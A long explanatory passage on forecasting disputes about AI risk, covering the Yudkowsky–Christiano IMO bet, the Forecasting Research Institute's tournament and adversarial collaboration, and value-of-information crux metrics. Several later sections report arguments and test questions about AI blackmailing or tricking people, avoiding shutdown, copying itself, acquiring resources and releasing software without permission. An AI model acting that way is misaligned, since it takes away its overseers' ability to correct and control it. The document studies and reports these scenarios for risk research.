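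The predictions about AI spending had the same defect. Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that the world would start to look a little more like Christiano's picture if a single project cost over $50 billion. He said a project costing $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. The two men rarely stated likelihood ratios. A reader who accepted this one and started at even odds would move to 95% in Christiano's favor on seeing such a project. But Christiano later said that he didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on training one model until after people had confronted the danger from AI. Lower spending wouldn't count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view either, because neither man had set a date for the prediction.

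Other proposals failed because the outcomes were hard to measure. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two, so he might have bet against smooth growth. Christiano replied that only a big jump in value would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, and that a commercial failure wouldn't. They couldn't work out how to define a jump. Yudkowsky also worried that competition between companies would hold down their income even if the technology became far more valuable.

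They came closer when Christiano said that single inventions should matter less as the field grew. He didn't expect another gain as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. He would be very surprised if an invention within the next few years helped as much as a fourfold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky expected more inventions on the scale of the transformer, so this looked like a real disagreement.

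Christiano then looked at the original transformer paper, which appeared to show a gain of about 100 times in translating English to German and 10 times in translating English to French. He was surprised and acknowledged that this counted against his view, but he stood by his prediction. He said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory at translation by a factor of ten the following year. They didn't turn this into a bet. They still had to decide which fields were crowded enough for a large gain to be surprising, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures needed to check.

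Yudkowsky and Christiano also considered the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave about a 40% chance of a proof before the end of the world if the world ended within about five years, and 65% if it ended later. The events differ, but if they are close enough to compare, a proof would favor Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 2. Christiano soon added that a proof wouldn't surprise him much. Neither man said how much human help an "automated proof" could include.

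By this point Christiano and Yudkowsky were both frustrated. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept saying events such as AlphaGo surprise people who reason from trends, yet wouldn't name the next event that would surprise them. If their forecasts agreed until the end, neither could claim the better record. Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen AlphaGo's victory either. Superforecasters had given it a 20% chance, and he hadn't disagreed.

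Yudkowsky saw Christiano's view as the strange one because it seemed to require a remarkably orderly world, in which investors find every promising route to powerful AI in good time. He thought someone who believed that should be able to make bold predictions that an ordinary superforecaster wouldn't. He also complained that people can always find a smooth curve afterwards. This complaint had some basis, since Christiano at first put AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, about five years ahead of the trend in computer Go, then raised his best guess to about ten within three hours. Christiano conceded in later comments that if he and Yudkowsky agreed about the near future, he had been wrong to claim the high ground.

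The transcripts did affect some onlookers. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered the probability of Christiano's four-year doubling by about four points, to 69%. In a survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). Nothing had yet happened to favor either man, so these people had changed their minds because of the arguments.

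### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found something to bet on in November 2021, in the comments under one of the transcripts. Several researchers had proposed a "grand challenge" to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students with six problems worth seven points each. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be at all surprised by a run of shocking results in automated proof in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano replied that he put the chance of a gold medal in 2024 at about 1%. He soon raised that to 2%, and gave less than 4% for a gold medal by the end of 2025.

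Another commenter mentioned that Metaculus put the chance of an AI meeting the challenge by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky answered that his own figure was at least 16%. Christiano then looked through ten past contests and decided that he had been overconfident. He judged that a very good automated prover would probably miss gold in four of them, might narrowly get it in another four, and would have a reasonable chance in the other two. In some years, four correct solutions out of six were enough for gold. An AI that failed one year could try again the next, and would eventually get an easier set of problems.

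In early 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final terms:

- **Gold medal.** An AI built before the contest wins gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the grand challenge's time limits and other conditions. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.
- **Hardest problem.** An AI built before one of the same four contests solves its hardest problem. Christiano gave this 4%. Yudkowsky gave no figure.
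- **How to pick the hardest problem.** It is problem 6, unless problem 6 is geometry, or problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. In either of those cases it is problem 3.

The grand challenge also required the developers to make their AI open source before the contest. Yudkowsky had excluded this condition because he was predicting that the ability would exist by the end of 2025, not that a company would give it away. Christiano didn't care about it either. They staked no money, only what Christiano called epistemic credit. The bet had most of what a pre-registration needs, including dates, probabilities and a promised update, but no judge. A reader partly filled that gap by setting up a question on the prediction market Manifold.

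Christiano also recorded how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also suspect that he was too confident about the future in general. If the AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, his views would shift in the same direction but by less. He gave a bronze or silver medal about a 20% chance, and that result wouldn't change his views at all.

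These promises imply that he thought an AI gold medal was about 13% likely in worlds heading for a fast takeoff and 6% likely in others, since he gave the medal an 8% chance overall and said it would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He therefore saw some link between the two, even though he described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

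### The 2024 and 2025 contests

No AI came close to a gold medal in 2022 or 2023. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the first five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits. Three former Olympiad medalists graded its answers and gave it 35 points, the threshold for gold. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems and received the same score, this time from the Olympiad's coordinators.

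| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of problem 3 | Combinatorics | Number theory |
| Subject of problem 6 | Algebra | Combinatorics |
| Hardest problem under the rule | Problem 3 | Problem 6 |
| Did these AI systems solve it? | No | No |
| Best AI score | 28 (silver level) | 35 (gold level) |

Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal, and the event to which Christiano had given 4% didn't happen. The exception in Christiano's rule mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. Because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. Without the exception, Christiano and his critics would have had to argue about whether an AI that took days had met the conditions.

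After OpenAI's announcement in 2025, one commenter under Christiano's post thought that the gold-level results didn't yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another pointed out that the ability plainly existed by the end of 2025, as Yudkowsky had predicted. The Manifold market rose to 93% and then resolved yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

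### How much the result should move anyone

Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning the gold medal and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. A reader who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better guide. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84/92 and that chance would have dropped only from 50% to 48%, because both men had expected AI to fail.

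The ratio depends heavily on when Christiano stopped revising his forecast. If he had kept his earlier figure of 4% for a gold medal, the ratio would have been 4, and the reader's probability would have moved to 80%. He doubled his figure after spending some time with old exam papers, which halved the ratio. Yudkowsky hadn't done the same research, and had said that he would need to look into the matter before going above 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance if he wanted more credit, but he didn't.

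Even the 67% holds only if these two percentages fairly represent two theories of AI. Christiano originally wrote that if Yudkowsky won, anyone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought this was far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and proposed a ratio of about 1.05, which would move that person's trust in Yudkowsky from 50% to 51%. Christiano agreed that the doubling was unreasonable as general advice and moved it to a footnote. He thought it would be reasonable not to update very much either way.

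He had good reasons for this. Christiano's theory of takeoff is about fields where many people have invested heavily and progress follows a trend. In 2021 few people were working on automated proof and there was hardly any trend to extend, so a sudden success was compatible with his theory. He also believed that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Yudkowsky's 16% didn't follow from his own theory either, but from a quick judgment that the Metaculus forecast was too low.

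A gold medal is also a noisy measure of mathematical ability. One commenter, a former Olympiad medalist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, pointed out that a program could collect many points on problems that suit machines. A specialized program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems of 2015 even if it could not solve the hardest. In 2025 the AI systems also scored 35 points and missed one problem, but they were general language models, not the specialized solvers the commenter had described.

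AI's path to gold doesn't clearly support Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff. AI went from one point below gold in 2024 to gold in 2025, after companies had spent heavily on improving their models' reasoning. Christiano could reasonably call that gradual progress in a field that had become crowded. Yudkowsky could reply that four years earlier, people who extrapolated from trends had thought the result very unlikely. Neither had given a probability for how AI would reach gold, so the bet can't show which reading is right. Astral Codex Ten had advised readers in advance to move "a little towards Eliezer" if AI won. By 2025, one commenter under the bet had lost track of which theories had led to the disagreement.

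The update Christiano had promised was also smaller than his headline figures suggest. AI had won gold in only one of the four years and hadn't solved the hardest problem in any of them, and he had said he would update less in that case. He hadn't said how much less, so nobody can check whether he kept the promise.

Christiano had wanted a larger portfolio of bets from the start. During the negotiations he imagined eight independent questions on which he gave 4% and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of the events happened, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 2 to 1 in Christiano's favor. If exactly one happened, it would be about 1.6 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. The two men agreed on only one bet, and even eight such bets would probably have left a reader unsure whom to believe.

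## A forecasting tournament and an adversarial collaboration, 2022–2023

Yudkowsky and Christiano had to invent their own procedure, and it produced a single bet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make long-range predictions, used more people and a more structured process. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. In 2023 it paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed.

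### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts took part. They answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers. Some of the questions would resolve within three years, and others not until 2100.

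Most forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but the answer to a question about 2100 won't be known in time to pay the winners. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper from the planning stage, argued that a new kind of tournament should also reward people for finding early warning signs of disaster. Participants in the tournament worked in teams and wrote explanations of their forecasts to change other people's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, bonuses went to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The institute wants to find out whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster.

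The two groups ended far apart on AI:

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and least about nuclear war. They were closer on the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. An AI did so before either date.

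Few people changed their minds, including the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is weak support, because someone who honestly expects the danger to arrive late would give the same forecasts. They also found that the most worried participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is stronger evidence.

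Participants gave more ordinary reasons in the discussion under the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had changed their mind in many conversations but perhaps never in a written comment thread. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI.

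Numbers this small also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected the effect to be weaker among superforecasters and experts, but it hadn't yet tested this.

### A longer argument between fewer people

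Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that a newcomer could absorb the case for AI risk in a few months of discussion while also answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underrated and had almost forgotten that intelligent people thought it was mostly hype. He also hadn't noticed any experts who knew much about machine learning.

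The institute had already run a follow-up study that could help test these criticisms when Alexander and McCluskey published them in July 2023. The study was an adversarial collaboration, a term that the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In an early case, researchers who disagreed about whether people should take part in setting their own goals jointly designed experiments to settle the question. Usually a neutral umpire makes sure that each side describes the other's view fairly, and the sides agree in advance which results should change their views. No experiment could settle what AI will do by 2100, so the institute asked participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their estimates.

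The most detailed account is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed article on the project in December 2025.

The 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The institute looked for 11 concerned participants who would put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of them also had strong records on short-range forecasts.

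The rival camps disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million.

The collaboration ran through April and May 2023. The skeptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might transform the world soon, along with other material on the risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute's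 staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

Staff and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. The staff then developed the most promising into four more carefully worded questions, and participants spent about an hour on each. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen.

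### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | April 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose slightly, while their average fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

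Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the debate seems to have had little effect. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These three account for about three-quarters of the fall in the group's average. Of the others, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

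These changes also cast some doubt on the conditional forecasts. Concerned participants often said that seeing particular AI policies adopted wouldn't change their estimates much. Within weeks, a few of them had changed their estimates substantially merely because governments were paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these responses seem inconsistent, and that little is known about how well people predict their own changes of mind.

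### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two groups hadn't understood each other, as critics suspected. If so, eight weeks of close contact should have brought their views closer together.

At the end, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's account of them. The two versions matched well. Both groups reported that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. Both also reported that the concerned group thought progress was fast, alignment was hard, and competition would make companies careless.

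Alex Lawsen, one of the participants, pointed out an exception in a comment under the researchers' online summary. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. The skeptics' version left this out. It may be the most important argument to miss, because it reverses the skeptics' own reasoning about the many steps to extinction.

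Most participants were satisfied with the other group (seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned), though some complained that the other side still misunderstood them. The report's summary cites "moderate evidence" against poor understanding as the explanation, but its conclusion calls the evidence strong. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and being able to repeat an argument is a low standard for understanding it.

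### Whether they expected different things by 2030

If the groups instead disagreed only about the next few years, like the first invented pair in the opening section, their forecasts for 2100 should have converged once both assumed the same answer to a question about those years.

This didn't happen with any of the questions they tried. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

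But 5% is what a single question could explain, and many questions will be resolved in the next few years. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. They also accept that better questions may exist, and that participants may have pictured different events when reading the same question. For example, a pessimist asked about an AI that resists shutdown may imagine one defying a government, while a skeptic imagines a harmless case that technically counts. The study therefore shows that no single question it tried would settle much, but it leaves open whether everything people learn by 2030 will together narrow the gap substantially.

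### Whether they expected different things later

The researchers found much clearer differences over the longer term. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

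The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. They had seen from self-driving cars that a machine can master most of a job but be held back for years by the last few difficult cases. They expected AI to take longer to develop physical skills than mental ones, and thought it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Some thought that AI would run out of useful text to learn from, and two said they would expect faster progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do. The median skeptic also saw a 20.4% chance, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because they had agreed not to.

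Concerned participants expected that AI matching human abilities would speed up AI research, so that far more capable systems would quickly follow. They also doubted that an AI would need robots, because it could get people to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them. The two groups also expected very different economic growth this century. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

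The two camps disagreed just as much about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics thought it could have any number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. One compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but don't try to exterminate worldwide. Another put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some fellow skeptics would find this too high. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. They argued that it might do so to take resources, which almost any ambitious goal would require, to stop people from switching it off, or as a side effect of building on a huge scale.

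The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median skeptic. They were closer on whether people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

Over a longer period and a wider range of harms, the gap shrank. One participant suggested a survey on outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median answers were:

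| When at least one of these first happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The often-quoted figures of 40% and 30% for the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years come from the last row. The skeptics' other three figures add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because each row is a separate median. This evidence suggests that many skeptics expect AI to become dangerous, but long after most people now alive have died.

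The two groups agree less closely than they appear to. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave "never" a lower probability than the skeptics' median of 70%. Also, nobody has shown that people can forecast technology a thousand years ahead, or even 80. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions that resolve within two years, and several participants said their long-range numbers were very rough.

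### Whether they disagree about more than AI

The last explanation was that the groups differed in how they thought about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humans would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans could live safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

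A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described how the two camps calculate the risk differently. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance, the product is about 3%. The skeptic takes this as the chance of extinction, but the concerned participant takes it as the chance of survival, which makes extinction about 97% likely. The two could agree about how uncertain each step is and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what happens if a step fails.

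Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Concerned participants would have lowered their estimates a good deal if leading alignment researchers became less worried, but most skeptics wouldn't have changed theirs. The researchers think each group assumed that people it trusted would change their minds only after seeing good evidence. They doubt that participants would simply copy their colleagues.

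The concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments more than the skeptical group did, but David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, objected to calling this a difference in worldview. In the discussion under the online summary, Mathers wrote that if concerned participants trust such arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts in the skeptical group, offered a kinder explanation. Sanders argued that skeptics can point to history, since no technology has wiped out humanity, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Mathers thought this was probably right but didn't think it helped the pessimists, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, however good the reason for making them.

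The study asked only about AI, so it couldn't settle whether the disagreement reflected a general difference in outlook. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from nuclear weapons and disease. That is consistent with a general difference in outlook, but it would also happen if some people gave higher probabilities to unlikely events. The researchers would like to test personality too. They noticed that the skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and more responsive to email, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to new experience.

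### Objections to the study

Mathers thought the skeptics' refusal to change their views counted against the pessimists, because a complicated argument is probably weaker than its supporters believe if careful people with good forecasting records spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. Lawsen answered that the institute had chosen these people for their skepticism, so failing to persuade them was much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. Lawsen added that their records came from political questions that resolved within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good. The two groups in the tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

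Mathers conceded the point about selection but noted that the tournament's superforecasters, who hadn't been selected for skepticism, hadn't changed their forecasts either. Sanders thought the result was still somewhat informative, because skeptics with low initial estimates could have raised them by a few points if the debate had exposed flaws in their reasoning. The two studies suggest that the arguments available in 2022 and 2023 persuaded few superforecasters. But the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't represent the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in general, because the institute recruited only people from opposite ends of the debate.

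The two groups also worked unequal hours. The institute asked for three to ten hours a week and paid for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total, the most the institute would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31. This strengthens the result against critics who thought skeptics needed more exposure to the case for AI risk, because the skeptics put in the time and hardly changed their minds. The study is a weaker test of the opposite suspicion, that concerned experts talk too much to people who agree with them. Only the skeptics were given the extra reading and expert sessions, and the concerned group had no similar course on why the risk might be low.

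Open Philanthropy's role raises a similar problem. The foundation paid for the study, its staff recommended or approved concerned participants and suggested reading for the skeptics, and one of its experts answered the skeptics' questions. The institute disclosed all of this. Any bias would probably have favored the concerned side, by giving it good advocates and a sympathetic reading list, so it can't easily explain why the skeptics didn't change their views. But the staff's part in choosing participants may have narrowed the range of concerned views, since people who worry about AI for reasons the staff found unconvincing were less likely to be invited.

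Ryan Greenblatt, another reader of the summary, objected to the definition of catastrophe. Greenblatt expected most AI takeovers to leave a growing economy and more than a million people alive, with humans having lost control of their future. The study's definition would miss about three-quarters of the existential catastrophes that Greenblatt thought AI might cause. Josh Rosenberg replied that the researchers had tried to include such outcomes but couldn't find wording that would let anyone judge whether they had happened, and that their concerned advisers had accepted the narrower version. The researchers had also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The median skeptic gave this 1% and the median concerned participant 32%, so most of the gap remained under a broader definition of mass death. This result doesn't address Greenblatt's point about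 takeovers in which few people die.

Greenblatt also found the dates of 2045 and 2450 hard to interpret, because it wasn't clear whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people freely chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served them well, or if humans gradually merged with machines. Rosenberg agreed that the question was highly imperfect, but thought the 405-year difference still showed something about how the two groups saw the future.

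### Belief change in other adversarial collaborations

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their original views too. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 participants from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and related fields, and 29 from 13 of the projects replied. About 34% of those who replied said they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

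The changes were usually modest. One respondent thought that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". Some people learned that their own theory held under certain conditions and their opponent's under others. One team discovered that the way it had analyzed its data was partly responsible for the conflict. Another respondent said the results had supported their side and the other team was "slow to come around".

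Even 34% may be too high for adversarial collaborations as a whole, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished their project. Opponents who fall out and give up are probably less likely to have learned from each other. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the AI study, where most participants changed their numbers at least slightly but few gave the other side's arguments as the reason.

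The scientists in the survey had also designed a test together and seen its result before anyone asked whether they had changed their minds. The participants in the AI study had only each other's arguments, and most of their questions won't resolve until 2030.

Rival camps can agree on a test that matters little to one or both of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, describes the difficulty. Researchers want experiments for which every theory makes a prediction, but a theory may need extra assumptions to make one, and its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction. The search for common ground can also lead researchers to test something peripheral to the theories. The Olympiad bet had the same weakness, since both men could estimate a probability but neither man's theory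 of AI depended on the outcome.

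## What the 2023 conditional forecasts said would change each camp's mind

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the best cruxes among the 37 questions in the 2023 study by considering both how likely each event was and how much it would change a participant's estimate of catastrophe. An event that would greatly raise a forecaster's estimate is still a poor crux if they give it a one-in-a-thousand chance, because they will almost certainly learn very little from waiting. The researchers therefore ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much one person expects to learn, and value of discrimination (VOD), which concerns the gap between two people's estimates.

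### What one person expects to learn

VOI starts from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a person who gives the ultimate question a probability p, entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when the person is certain either way, and highest, at about 0.30, when p is 50%. A forecaster can work out how uncertain they would be after each answer to C, and average the two:

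VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

Rosenberg and colleagues derive the same quantity differently. They score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then calculate how much a forecaster expects their score on U to improve after learning C. This expected improvement equals the expected fall in entropy.

In the researchers' example, Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her other answers are in the table.

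| | Alice's P(U) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.2173 |
| If C happens | 28% | 0.2575 |
| If C doesn't happen | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

The average entropy after Alice learns whether C happens is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887, or 0.2128. The VOI is 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045. If C happens, Alice will be less certain than before, because 28% is closer to 50%, but on average she expects to become slightly more certain.

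The number 0.0045 is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the highest value any question could have. The best possible question would tell Alice whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That would remove all of her uncertainty, so the maximum is her present entropy of 0.2173, and C's value is about 2.1% of it. That percentage is small even though C would move her estimate by 8 points one way or 4 the other, but it is about what the concerned group's best questions scored for its median member.

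VOI measures how much a person expects an answer to change their view, but not in which direction. Two people can both find a question very informative and draw opposite conclusions from the answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used VOI to rate another set of questions, which they drew from interviews with AI experts.

### What an answer does to a disagreement

For VOD, the researchers first need a measure of how much two people disagree. If one gives U a probability p and the other gives it q, their disagreement is

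D(p, q) = (p − q) × (logit p − logit q)

where logit p is the base-10 logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). This is the sum of two gains. One is the improvement in score that the first person could expect from adopting the second person's forecast if the second is right, and the other is the same with the roles reversed. The formula multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log odds, so it counts the difference between 0.1% and 1% as well as the difference between 20% and 30%.

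VOD is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer:

VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't]

The weight w is the geometric mean of the two people's odds on C, converted back to a probability. A positive VOD marks a convergent crux, which should bring the pair closer together, and a negative one marks a divergent crux. The percent of maximum is the VOD divided by the pair's present disagreement, which is the highest possible VOD because an ideal question would eliminate the disagreement.

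In another of the researchers' examples, one person is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and puts the chance of doom at 60% whether or not it does. The other gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving. This person puts the chance of doom at 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, which is about 1% overall. Their current disagreement is 0.59 × 2.17, or about 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise probability for AGI is 50%, so the average disagreement afterwards is 0.765, and the VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the maximum.

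All of this convergence comes from their disagreement about whether AGI will arrive. A coherent person expects that learning the answer to a question will, on average, leave their estimate unchanged. Two people who agree on how likely each answer is must therefore expect the gap between their estimates to stay the same or grow on average. So a question can be a convergent crux only for people who disagree about how likely each answer is.

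### The METR question

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and escape deactivation "in the wild". METR, called ARC Evals in 2023, tests whether leading AI models could pose catastrophic risks. Either group could test the models in real conditions or close simulations, and would apply its own standard of effectiveness.

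The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. One of the study's two versions of this question was the best convergent crux that would resolve by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next-best question, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, came first for seven pairs.

The often-quoted 5% comes from the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

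| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

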